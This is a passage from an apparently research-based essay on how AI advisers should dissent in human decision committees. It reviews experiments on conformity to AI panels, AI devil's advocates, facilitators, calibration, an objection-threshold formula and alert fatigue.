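This looks much like Asch's result. With only two possible answers, an AI that broke with a wrong majority was siding with the participant, who then resisted the majority far more often. But the right-hand columns show that when the majority was correct, a dissenting AI made people about as reluctant to accept the right answer as it had made them to accept a wrong one. People who had initially disagreed with the AI majority ended up no more accurate with a dissenting AI than with a unanimous panel, and perhaps slightly less. Tsuchiya and Baba also relied on dissent that arose when the AIs happened to disagree, rather than creating it, and those cases may have been harder. When panels of five split three to two, the advice did not improve accuracy, and people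 became less confident.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, controlled who disagreed. Each of their 127 participants chatted with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents opposed them. They changed least when one agent opposed them and two took their side. In a third version, two agents began on the participant's side and switched to the opposing side one after the other. By the end, this gradual shift had raised people's confidence more than a lone opponent had. Lee and Lee suggest that the shift felt like evidence piling up, although the agents were following a script. They measured changes of opinion, not whether the new opinions were better. Other experiments have come closer to the adviser's job by putting a deliberately dissenting AI into a human group.

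### When AI agents make up more of the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the share of AI participants more widely. They filled 24 seats with people and AI agents, paired them at random for 40 rounds, and had both partners in each pair write a sentence describing the same abstract shape. The more similar the two sentences were, the more each participant earned. Nobody knew whether their partner was human. The researchers then measured how similar the descriptions had become across the whole group.

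| Share of AI agents | Strength of the final consensus |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 8% higher than with no agents |
| 33.3% | 23% lower |
| 50% | 14.5% lower |
| 75% | 0.725 |

With few agents, the group agreed more strongly than people did without agents, and mostly on the kind of description people gave. When agents held a third or half of the seats, they and the people pushed for different descriptions, and agreement fell. At 75%, the group agreed strongly again, but on the agents' kind of description, listing triangles and squares where people had described a sitting rabbit. The people in these groups were less satisfied with the final description. The agents had an advantage from the start because they all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were already alike. They also changed their descriptions less than people did.

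One AI adviser on a committee with seven human members holds one of eight seats, or 12.5%. At that share, the agents seemed to move towards the people more than the reverse, though with only three agents the difference could be chance. An ordinary model may therefore help a committee agree on what it already thinks. In another version, where agents held a third of the seats, Chen and colleagues instructed them to stick to their own wording. Consensus fell by another 10%, but the agents' influence on the ideas in the final description, relative to their influence on its wording, more than doubled. A stubborn adviser might gain influence over the substance in the same way, but it might also reduce agreement.

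Describing a shape has no right answer. Chen and colleagues also ran only one session at each share of AI participants, so the peculiarities of a single group could explain some of these differences. The larger shares are still relevant, because if six members each bring a personal AI assistant, half the participants are AI. If the assistants run on the same model, their agreement is also much weaker evidence than agreement among six people who reached their views separately.

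### Dismissing the machine

Members can also make the opposite error of rejecting a correct objection. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, people overrode the AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the advice they overrode was correct. The published rates imply that the AI was right roughly three quarters of the time, and that people rejected about 28% of its good advice and 39% of its bad advice. This is only slightly better than if they had ignored the quality of the advice. The physicians who worked with CORA rejected 36% of the answers that would have corrected their mistakes.

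People also give too little weight to advice from other people, so these figures don't show that people rejected the advice because it came from a machine. The most direct evidence on this comes from Chen and colleagues, whose participants reviewed some of their partners' descriptions after the game, guessed whether each partner was human, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the wording. Their ratings were about half a point lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, after allowing for how similar the descriptions were. But they may have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description. The reluctance disappeared in the group where agents held 75% of the seats.

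Deference also depends on the subject. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people were less willing to switch to a single AI's correct prediction about reoffending or dating than about income. One participant, explaining a reoffending prediction, said it would be wrong to let the AI take responsibility. Earlier research also conflicts: *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Logg and colleagues in which people preferred an algorithm's forecasts to a person's, and work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm that outperformed humans. A board may well resist an AI's objection to a decision about one patient's treatment, even if the same people would accept its objection to a dosage calculation.

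### Why silence and agreement persuade

An adviser affects the committee even when it doesn't object. In the trivia tournaments, teams whose wrong answer matched that of one of their AIs missed the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Skilled teams were especially prone to this. The AI had given the team no new argument, but its agreement seems to have reassured the players that they could stop looking. People in the panel experiments also became more confident when the AIs were unanimous and less confident when a single AI dissented. Some of Lee and Lee's participants, however, dismissed the AIs that supported them as "yes-men".

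An adviser that changes its mind in public may be even more persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people discussed healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them. Some conversations included a second AI, introduced as a fellow participant, that was doubtful at first and then agreed. People in those conversations changed their attitudes more than people who talked only to the persuader. People changed less when the second AI stayed unconvinced. An adviser that objects and then gives in could therefore strengthen support for the leading option, much as Asch's partner did by rejoining the majority.

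None of these experiments tested the adviser's silence. However, members who know that the adviser speaks up when it finds a problem are right to treat its silence as some evidence that all is well. The strength of that evidence depends on which problems the adviser would have caught, and members can't tell that from the silence alone. Suppose the leading option is right in 80 decisions out of 100, and the adviser objects to 12 of the 20 wrong options and 8 of the 80 right ones. It is then silent 80 times, and the leading option is right in 72 of those, or 90%. If the adviser shares most of the committee's blind spots, it might object to only 4 of the 20 wrong options and the same 8 right ones. It is then silent 88 times, and the leading option is right in 82% of those, barely above the original 80%.

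A member who takes the second adviser's silence as approval may drop a doubt that was worth raising. To prevent this, the adviser could briefly say what it has and hasn't checked whenever it has no objection. On a tumour board, for example, it might say that it compared the proposed treatment with the guideline but had no information about the patient's wishes. Members would then know that they still had to consider those wishes. This seems sensible but needs testing, because a list of completed checks could also make members overconfident.

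### Comparing the safeguards

It is easy to make people rely on AI more or less, but a committee needs its members to get better at telling good objections from bad ones. There is little evidence that the usual safeguards help them do this.

One proposal is for the adviser to give its reasons without a verdict, so that members have to think the matter through. The available experiments mostly tested reasons together with a verdict, and their results are not encouraging. Venerina and colleagues presented 165 people with moral dilemmas and, in some groups, with answers that went against common moral views. An "AI" (actually a set of recordings) that added a sentence or two of justification swayed people considerably more than one that gave only answers, and nearly as much as a unanimous group of humans. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased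 AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations did not solve the problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explaining the advice and breaking it down by type of data raised the share of trials in which people relied on it appropriately from 61.8% to 66.9%. This was because people followed the AI more often, and they did not get better at recognising its mistakes.

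Reasons can still help if members can check them. Gor and colleagues found that teams gave up wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation pointed to specific clues in the question. But the features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, were not the ones that predicted whether the AI was right. Leaving out the verdict may achieve little, because members can guess it if the adviser lists three problems with the leading option and none with the alternative.

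The adviser could avoid this by giving the case for and against each option. Tsuchiya and Baba propose a similar structured summary of pros and cons for panels of AIs, but they did not test it. They also warn that a summary can filter out disagreement people need to see. The closest evidence comes from the panels that split three to two, where people saw nearly balanced advice and became no more accurate. A balanced summary suits decisions on which the adviser has no strong view. But if the adviser has good reason to think the leading option is wrong, giving both sides equal space hides its most useful information. A balanced summary also takes longer than a single objection.

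Members could also ask each other for a second opinion. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2023) found that letting people decide whether to consult a peer could reduce over-reliance on AI, in some cases without making them reject more good advice. Committee members already have peers to ask, though those peers are less useful if they have all just read the same objection.

The easiest safeguard to recommend is for members to record their own judgment before they see the adviser's, but this doesn't fully prevent deference. The physicians who used CORA, the people with panels of AIs and the trivia teams all answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. Those studies had no comparison group that saw the AI first, so they can't show how much answering first helped. People do still seem to benefit from the AI when they answer first. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial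 by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, whether it was used as a first or second opinion.

It probably matters whether members record their judgments privately or agree on one together before they see the AI's advice. In the experiment by Natali and colleagues, all the students first answered a puzzle alone. Some teams then agreed on an answer before they saw the AI's, while the others saw the AI's answer before they talked. The teams that talked first accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its correct ones, and got 75% right overall, compared with 79% for the others. But they had only one minute to consider the advice instead of two, and with so few teams, a gap that small could easily be chance. Even so, if an adviser objects after a committee has agreed, it has to undo the agreement as well as make its point.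 It therefore seems better to collect private judgments and then hear from the adviser before opening the discussion.

The main advantage of recording judgments first is that the committee can learn how its members respond to the adviser. The private notes described earlier already contain each member's preferred option and the chance that it is wrong. If members also note their preferred option after the adviser has spoken, the chair can later count how often they gave up a right answer because of a false objection, and how often they kept a wrong one despite a correct objection. A designer can use those two rates to decide when the adviser should speak. The committee's own record is a better guide for this than results from dermatologists answering questions alone or online workers guessing incomes.

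## Choosing how the adviser dissents

Suppose an investment committee is about to buy a company, and the adviser has reason to doubt the plan. It could argue against the purchase simply because its role is to oppose the majority. If the committee also uses a forecasting model that recommends buying, the adviser could challenge that recommendation instead. It could pass on an analyst's doubt without naming the analyst, or ask whether anyone knows something about the company that hasn't come up. Or it could say that it disagrees and estimate the chance that the purchase will lose money. Researchers have tried most of these approaches with human groups, but only some of the tasks had a right answer, so only those tasks could show whether the groups decided better.

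### Arguing with the majority or with another AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, compared a critic of the majority with a critic of an AI's recommendation. Groups of three predicted whether criminal defendants had reoffended within two years. Each member made a private prediction and saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp. The group then discussed the case by chat, and the majority's final prediction became its decision. The researchers scored the decisions against what each defendant had gone on to do. They had deliberately trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with few earlier crimes. In the cases they used, it predicted correctly for 37.5% of those defendants and 62.5% of everyone else.

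Of the 120 groups, 24 had no critic. The others had one that ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. It opposed either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's. Some critics posted three short criticisms at the start and then stayed silent. The interactive critics took part in the discussion, and each time a member posted a message they followed a three-step rule:

1. Classify the message as an analysis of the case, a question to the others, or neither. Continue only if it is an analysis.
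2. Check whether the analysis supports the prediction that the critic is supposed to oppose. If it doesn't, stay silent.
3. If it does, use the whole discussion so far to write one or two sentences challenging the member's reasoning.

In one group, a member cited a defendant's 19 earlier crimes to argue that he would reoffend. This supported RiskComp's prediction, which the critic was opposing, so the critic replied that the current charge was only a misdemeanour. The member complained that there was "no time to rethink".

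Only the interactive critic of RiskComp significantly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). For decisions scored as right or wrong, that is at most about 7 percentage points, or half a case out of the eight each group judged. The researchers compared four kinds of critic with the same control groups, so one result this close to the usual cut-off for significance could well be due to chance. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on, and no critic significantly reduced reliance on RiskComp's wrong predictions. It is therefore unclear whether the critic helped by exposing the AI's mistakes, as intended.

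Members of groups with this critic wrote about 200 more words than those without one. They rated their own performance lowest of the five sets of groups, and found their teammates' information less precise and less useful than people without a critic did. Chiang and colleagues suspect the constant argument made them uncomfortable. This critic was the only version that seemed to improve decisions, but a designer who relied on these ratings would have rejected it.

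Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. The critic may have been unconvincing, or it may have lowered people's confidence, since groups discussed less when the interactive critic opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. The interactive critic opposed the majority in only 17 groups, and a current model would probably argue better. The difference in accuracy between opposing the majority and opposing RiskComp was also not significant (p = 0.064), so the experiment doesn't establish that an adviser should challenge an AI rather than the committee.

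A critic can target the AI's recommendation or the option the majority favors. These are the same when the majority agrees with the AI, but when the majority rejects the AI's recommendation, a critic of the AI ends up defending the majority's option. This critic may suit a committee that relies too heavily on a forecasting tool, as groups often do, but it can't be the committee's only source of dissent.

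### Speaking up for a junior member

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied a member who has something to lose by disagreeing. The researchers put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. The researchers told seniors to protect the company's stability and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the two usually preferred different options. Seniors also believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus, though everyone was paid the same in the end.

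Every group did one of the tasks without AI. For the other task, all 24 groups had an AI that posted a counterargument to the majority's view after every eight messages. In 12 of these groups, the junior could also send the AI private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this. In an earlier design paper, *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had expected such relaying to spare members a direct confrontation and make them feel safer. An ordinary anonymous channel hides who disagrees but reveals that somebody does, whereas here the seniors would think the doubt came from the AI.

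The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. The first column covers all 24 juniors, and the others cover 12 each.

| Junior's rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Had influence on the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

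The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied but didn't make them feel much safer. Relaying lowered both their satisfaction and their sense of safety. Some juniors said they had watched the group ignore their ideas. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors also disliked waiting for the AI's turn, and one said the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

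Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment measured how people felt and how much they wrote, not whether they decided well. The groups still sided with the seniors about 80% of the time, so a junior who is happier with the process may have no more influence over the result.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains in satisfaction from counterarguments among 48 people in 12 groups. The ratings match those of the 12 groups that received only counterarguments in the 2026 paper, so these are probably the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. If they are, the two papers together show that relaying did more harm than is apparent from the table. Juniors in the relaying groups would have initially rated their comfort in expressing opinions at 4.83, compared with 3.67 for the other juniors, and their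 rating would then have fallen by about 1.7 points.

Secret relaying can also mislead the rest of the committee. One senior in a relaying group thought the junior was speaking up more because the AI, at least, was on the junior's side. But some of the AI's messages may have been the junior's own opinions, in which case the group mistook one person's doubt for two independent ones. The adviser also can't honestly give its own probability for a doubt it hasn't examined.

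A more honest adviser would say that a member had raised the doubt, and state separately whether it had found support for that doubt in the file. Lee and colleagues did not test this open relaying, which might work better because seniors would know they were answering a colleague. But it reveals that somebody disagrees, which could be risky on a committee of four. Private notes from every member protect a dissenter better, because nobody stands out by writing one.

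### Asking for missing facts

An adviser can also challenge a committee without taking a position, by asking for facts that nobody has mentioned. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested this by giving 281 groups a hidden-profile task. Each group of five had to choose one of three cities for a sporting event, and the facts each member received favoured the wrong city. In 70 groups, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds. Its instructions were to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of the pros and cons. Other groups had a human facilitator with the same instructions, a single reminder to share information, or no help.

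The AI got groups to share more facts, mainly by drawing out the least active members. But neither the AI nor the human facilitator significantly improved the decisions. This fits Klocke's finding that exchanging more facts helps little unless members also give some weight to the new ones.

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had better results with a more selective AI in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members knew the same four facts about each candidate, and each member knew two more that the others did not. After a new message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by suggesting another candidate. The devil's advocate rating went up when the group agreed quickly and nobody objected. If the highest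 rating was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that type of message, but the system discarded it if somebody had posted in the meantime. The AI did not know the facts about the candidates, so it could not give the group the answer.

A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate. Without AI, 15 of 46 groups succeeded (32.6%). When the AI wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), and the result was the same when it wrote to each member privately. Groups with the AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may have come from winning over the last holdout where two members were already right. Members revealed on average 1.7 of the six unshared facts about the best candidate in groups without AI, hardly more (1.9) when the AI wrote privately, and 2.3 when it wrote to the whole group.

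Most participants saw at least one devil's advocate message, but the experiment did not test those messages separately from the summaries and encouragement. It is also unclear why this AI helped and GPT-4o didn't. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model and smaller groups, and their AI spoke only when it rated a message as useful.

An adviser that asks for facts can't wrongly accuse the committee of making a mistake, but it relies on somebody in the room having the answer. A specific question seems more promising than a general appeal to share information. On a tumour board, for example, the adviser could ask whether anyone has discussed the risks of surgery with the patient, if the file doesn't mention it.

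### Facilitators that people liked

Chiang, Alsobay and Córdova and their colleagues could score decisions in their three experiments because the tasks had right answers. Two Google DeepMind studies, with 879 people in all, used tasks without right answers, so decisions could not be scored in the same way. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to divide donations among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. In each of three rounds, members proposed their own split between three charities, talked by chat for five minutes and then proposed a new split. The more a group agreed, the more its choices counted towards the actual donations.

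The first study, with 204 people, compared facilitators running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, all given a simple instruction to help the group agree. The second, with 675 people, used Gemini and gave each group one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that watched for common failures of discussion. The last was the closest to a dissenting adviser because it spoke most often when people agreed too early or without giving reasons.

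Neither facilitator in the second study significantly increased agreement, perhaps because groups already agreed closely after talking. People still preferred having one, and many said it had made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal, and groups sent about 14 messages per round instead of 15. In the first study, people liked Haiku least, though it left them the most room to talk. Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote around five times as many words as the three humans combined.

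The facilitators also affected where the money went. Compared with rounds that had no facilitator, the share given to the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that watched for failures, and 3.8 points lower with the one that summarised. Parisi and colleagues concluded from the transcripts that the AI often repeated unusual proposals and so made them seem more legitimate. There is no correct way to divide the money, so the change may not have been for the worse. But an adviser that repeats one member's position can influence the decision without expressing an opinion of its own.

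### Can an AI dissent genuinely?

Nemeth's experiments suggest that assigned dissent improves people's thinking less than genuine dissent does. Chiang and colleagues hoped that an AI could offer genuine opposing views without any human risking unpopularity. But their AI critics' dissent was still assigned, because they opposed whatever the majority or RiskComp had predicted and would have argued the reverse if the prediction had been different. The AI that Lee and colleagues used in 2026 had the same problem. It opposed the current consensus, so its position shifted when the consensus did. Seniors noticed this and took the AI less seriously.

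If Nemeth's explanation is right, the value of dissent depends on whether members can change the critic's mind, so a committee doesn't have to settle whether an AI can really believe anything. An adviser could make its own estimate of how likely the leading option is to be wrong, object only when that estimate is high, and lower it when a member gives a good answer. Members would then have a reason to argue properly with the adviser.

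Such an objection also gives members more information. In the earlier example, the adviser objects to 12 of the 20 wrong options and 8 of the 80 right ones, so when it objects, the leading option is wrong 60% of the time. A devil's advocate objects to all 100, so when it objects, the leading option is wrong 20% of the time, which is the rate members would have assumed without the objection. Members learn nothing from the fact that a devil's advocate objects, though its arguments may be good.

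A labelled devil's advocate has some advantages. It will attack an option even if the adviser's own estimate wrongly favours it, so it can sometimes uncover a mistake that the adviser and the committee share. Members may also be less likely to defer to an AI if they know its role is to object. The only critic that raised accuracy in Chiang and colleagues' study was a labelled devil's advocate.

None of these experiments compared an adviser in a labelled role with one that objects only when its own estimate differs from the group's. In a fair test, researchers would use cases where the adviser disagrees and give every group the same objection. They would tell some groups only that the adviser disagrees, and tell the others that it was also assigned to criticise. Both descriptions would be true. The researchers could then compare how often the two sets of groups decided correctly.

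Until somebody runs that test, having the adviser object on the basis of its own estimate seems the better default. The chair can still ask it for the strongest case against the leading option, as long as the adviser says it is making the case on request.

### Being honest about the role

Members need to know what kind of statement they are hearing, because a considered disagreement deserves more weight than an argument made as an exercise. The adviser can make this clear with a short phrase such as "I disagree", "You asked me for the case against", "A member has raised this doubt", or "I have no view, but the file doesn't mention this". It should also say when it switches from one kind to another. When asked for the case against an option, it shouldn't go on to claim that the option is probably wrong.

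Lee and colleagues labelled every message from their AI as coming from an AI. Several participants said they might have paid more attention if they had thought a person was writing. But if the adviser were disguised, or its objections presented as a colleague's, members would be judging the argument by a false source, and they might stop trusting the adviser altogether once they found out. Some participants already suspected a hidden agenda when the AI asked questions that seemed unrelated to the discussion.

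If the adviser can relay doubts, every member, including the most senior, should know that it can. Lee and colleagues also suggest letting the sender edit and approve the wording and choose when the message appears. This would address several of the juniors' complaints, but the group might still ignore the message.

### Wording and frequency

Lee and colleagues instructed their AI to begin by agreeing with the group and then gently ask a question. This may keep the discussion friendly, but a hurried board could miss the objection. The Joint Chiefs' phrase "a fair chance" shows how easily people can mistake polite doubt for approval. None of these experiments varied the wording while keeping the objection the same, so there is little evidence on how blunt an adviser should be.

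The adviser should probably state its disagreement first, give one specific reason, and end with a question that somebody can answer. It might tell the investment committee, "I think there is a 40% chance that this purchase loses money. The memo assumes that the two largest customers will renew, but both contracts end in March. Has anyone spoken to them?" This takes about 15 seconds to say and gives the members something to check.

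Critics lose their audience when they repeat themselves. Some people who worked with Chiang and colleagues' critics began to ignore them because of the repetition, and others were annoyed when the critics demanded information that wasn't in the case. One member told the group to "Let the devil dance by its own". Lee and colleagues' system compares each new message with earlier ones to avoid repetition, but one senior in their 2025 paper still found the AI helpful at first and then increasingly ignored it.

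Speaking on a fixed schedule, such as every eight messages or every 90 seconds, makes the problem worse. The adviser has to speak even when it has nothing useful to add, and it may have to hold back a good objection until its turn. In the second DeepMind study, 71 participants asked for fewer interruptions from the summarising facilitator, although 39 wanted more guidance from it. An adviser that speaks only when it has a reason suits a committee better. After objecting once, it could reply if a member answers the objection, but otherwise leave the matter to the committee.

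The committee then has to respond to the objection. Lee and colleagues suggest that each member give a short reply or an updated rating before the group decides. If time is short, the chair could instead ask one member to answer the objection aloud and have the answer recorded in the minutes.

### To the chair or to everyone

The experiments provide only indirect evidence on who should receive an objection, because none of them sent objections to a chair alone. Córdova and colleagues came closest by comparing private messages to each member with messages to the whole group. Both worked equally well by their measure of success. Participants rated the facilitator more favourably when it messaged the whole group, and only those groups revealed significantly more unshared facts about the best candidate than groups without AI. Private messages instead reduced the share of the discussion that members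 spent repeating what everyone already knew.

Sending objections to the chair first would save time, since the chair could drop those that rest on a misunderstanding. It would also avoid embarrassing a colleague over a simple mistake. However, the chair often favours the leading option and may be the person least willing to hear the objection. Schlesinger's memo reached Kennedy, but the group didn't discuss it. An objection that only the chair has seen also gives no support to a member with private doubts.

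The adviser should normally address the whole committee, but it should raise some matters with the chair in private, such as a possible conflict of interest or confidential information about a member. If the chair decides not to share an objection, the adviser should keep a record of it, so that whoever later reviews the decision can see what the committee was not told.

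## Deciding when the adviser should object

An adviser can have good reason to object even when the leading option is probably right. If a mistake would be serious and the objection takes 15 seconds, a 30% chance of error may be enough to justify objecting. But that estimate has to be accurate, and the adviser has to take into account the good decisions its objections will overturn.

### Calibration

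An adviser is calibrated if the probabilities of error it states match how often the leading option proves wrong. For example, about 30% of the decisions it gives a 30% chance of error should turn out wrong. The table compares a calibrated adviser with an alarmist one, which ranks the decisions in the same order but overstates every risk. The numbers are invented and describe a committee that made 200 decisions, 20 of them wrong.

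| Decisions | Proved wrong | Observed error rate | Calibrated adviser stated | Alarmist adviser stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 59 | 4 | 7% | 7% | 30% |
| 29 | 8 | 28% | 28% | 60% |
| 12 | 6 | 50% | 50% | 90% |

Calibration alone isn't enough. An adviser that said "10%" every time would be perfectly calibrated for this committee, but it couldn't tell members which decisions to review.

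Current models can be badly overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked a model how likely it was to resolve each of 87 mathematical problems. The model's average answer was 62%, but it resolved 10% of them. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it went on to resolve. An adviser that overrates its own reasoning like this will also overstate the chance that the committee is wrong whenever the two disagree. Designers can't solve this simply by picking the most accurate model. Of the 15 leading models tested in *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

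If the ranking is sound, a designer can correct the numbers using the committee's record. For example, when the alarmist adviser arrives at 60%, it would tell the committee 28%. This takes a long record, because 8 errors in 29 decisions are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 46%. A designer with access to the model's internal workings may have a quicker way. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, which their stated confidence barely reflects. Adjusting the stated confidence to match that signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold.

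AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads clinicians' notes during patient visits at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. It shows green if it detects no problems, yellow for a warning that clinicians can choose to open, and red for one they must acknowledge. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) had independent physicians look for errors in the finished records.

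| Final colour | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours ranked diagnoses and treatments correctly but were no guide to errors in the choice of tests. A fifth of the green diagnoses were wrong, so the absence of a warning was weak reassurance. The error rates are also uncertain, because two physicians rating the same record agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A committee should therefore define a wrong decision before it starts counting errors.

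### The objection threshold

The objection threshold is the probability of error above which the adviser speaks. To derive it, let p be the probability that the leading option is wrong. An objection makes the committee reverse a wrong choice with probability a, which avoids a loss L. It makes the committee reverse a right choice with probability b, which causes a loss M. The interruption itself causes a loss c either way, in the same units as L and M.

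On average, then, an objection gains paL and costs (1 − p)bM + c. It pays when

paL > (1 − p)bM + c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(aL + bM) > bM + c, so the adviser should object when

**p > (bM + c) / (aL + bM)**

Suppose a = 0.4, b = 0.1, L = M = 100 and c = 2. The threshold is 12/50, or 0.24. If members defer more to false objections, so that b rises to 0.3, the threshold becomes 32/70, or about 0.46. With the rates measured among the physicians who used CORA (a = 0.64 and b = 0.35), it would be 0.37.

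The stakes affect the threshold as much as deference does. If missing an error is five times as bad as abandoning a right choice (L = 500), the original threshold falls from 0.24 to about 0.06. A tumour board might face such stakes when it favours an irreversible operation over waiting a week for another scan. But if c is at least as large as aL, the adviser should stay silent even when it is certain of an error, because members are too unlikely to listen.

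Others have built similar reasoning into advice systems. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) models a machine that accounts for how likely people are to follow its advice and can withhold it. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) describes a system that advises only when it estimates at least a 50% chance of acceptance, and that is penalised for each disagreement during training. That acceptance rule is risky for a committee, because an adviser following it would not warn a stubborn committee about a disastrous plan. Under the formula, the adviser would still object if L were large enough.

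### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every false objection as a loss, even one the committee ignores, because it takes up time. But the pilot-selection experiment showed that mistaken dissent can bring out useful facts, and members who answer a false objection may improve a plan that was already right. If this benefit is worth 5 units, it offsets half of the average 10-unit loss from a false objection, and the threshold falls from 0.24 to 0.16.

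False objections can also make members pay less attention to later ones. If each false objection does 5 units of harm this way, and the extra thought is worth nothing, the threshold rises to 0.31. Weather forecasters face the same problem. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, notes that researchers still dispute whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, but that the thresholds forecasters use make sense only if false alarms have this effect.

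The formula also assumes that a committee that abandons a wrong option will choose a right one, which is less likely with four options than with two. It treats a and b as fixed, though members will probably take "80%" more seriously than "25%". A designer should therefore treat the result as a starting point and revise it as the committee's record grows.

### Base rates and false objections

With a threshold of 0.24, the calibrated adviser objects to the 41 decisions in the bottom two rows of the first table. Of these, 14 were wrong and 27 were right, so only 34% of its objections are correct. It still catches 70% of the wrong decisions and objects to 15% of the right ones. Most of its objections are incorrect because the committee makes nine right decisions for every wrong one.

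An adviser with this record can still be worth having. At a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, its objections correct 5.6 wrong decisions on average and overturn 2.7 right ones. The interruptions do as much harm as another 0.8 wrong decisions, so the committee ends up about two decisions better off. The alarmist adviser would use the same threshold but object 100 times, leaving the committee three decisions worse off. With b at 0.3, even the calibrated adviser's 41 objections would leave the committee a little over three decisions worse off.

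If the adviser could cut its false objections from 27 to 9 and still catch 14 errors, 61% of its objections would be correct, and the committee would gain even with b at 0.3. Raising the threshold can't achieve this. At a threshold of 0.46, the adviser would object only to the 12 decisions in the bottom row and would miss eight of those 14 errors. To make fewer false objections and still catch those errors, the adviser needs better information, such as a missing pathology report or the customer contracts behind a forecast.

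The share of correct objections also depends on how often the committee is wrong. If 60 of the 200 decisions were wrong, an adviser that caught 70% of errors and objected to 15% of right decisions would be correct in 67% of its objections. If only four were wrong, it would be correct in about 9%. An adviser that did well on a board's most difficult patients could therefore become a nuisance on routine ones, where the board makes fewer mistakes, even if it was just as good at spotting errors.

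### Alert fatigue

Hospitals have long experience with prescribing software that warns doctors too often. The warnings cover allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can override them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, so a high override rate can mean the alerts are poor, clinicians are ignoring good ones, or both.

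More recent override rates also vary widely. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a Saudi hospital had overridden 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reported a rate of 37% for alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers, ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology.

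Alert fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts as they receive more of them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance also fell as more of the reminders repeated earlier ones about the same patient. But clinicians' response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. This suggests that the number and repetition of alerts matter more than how long they have been in use, although clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways.

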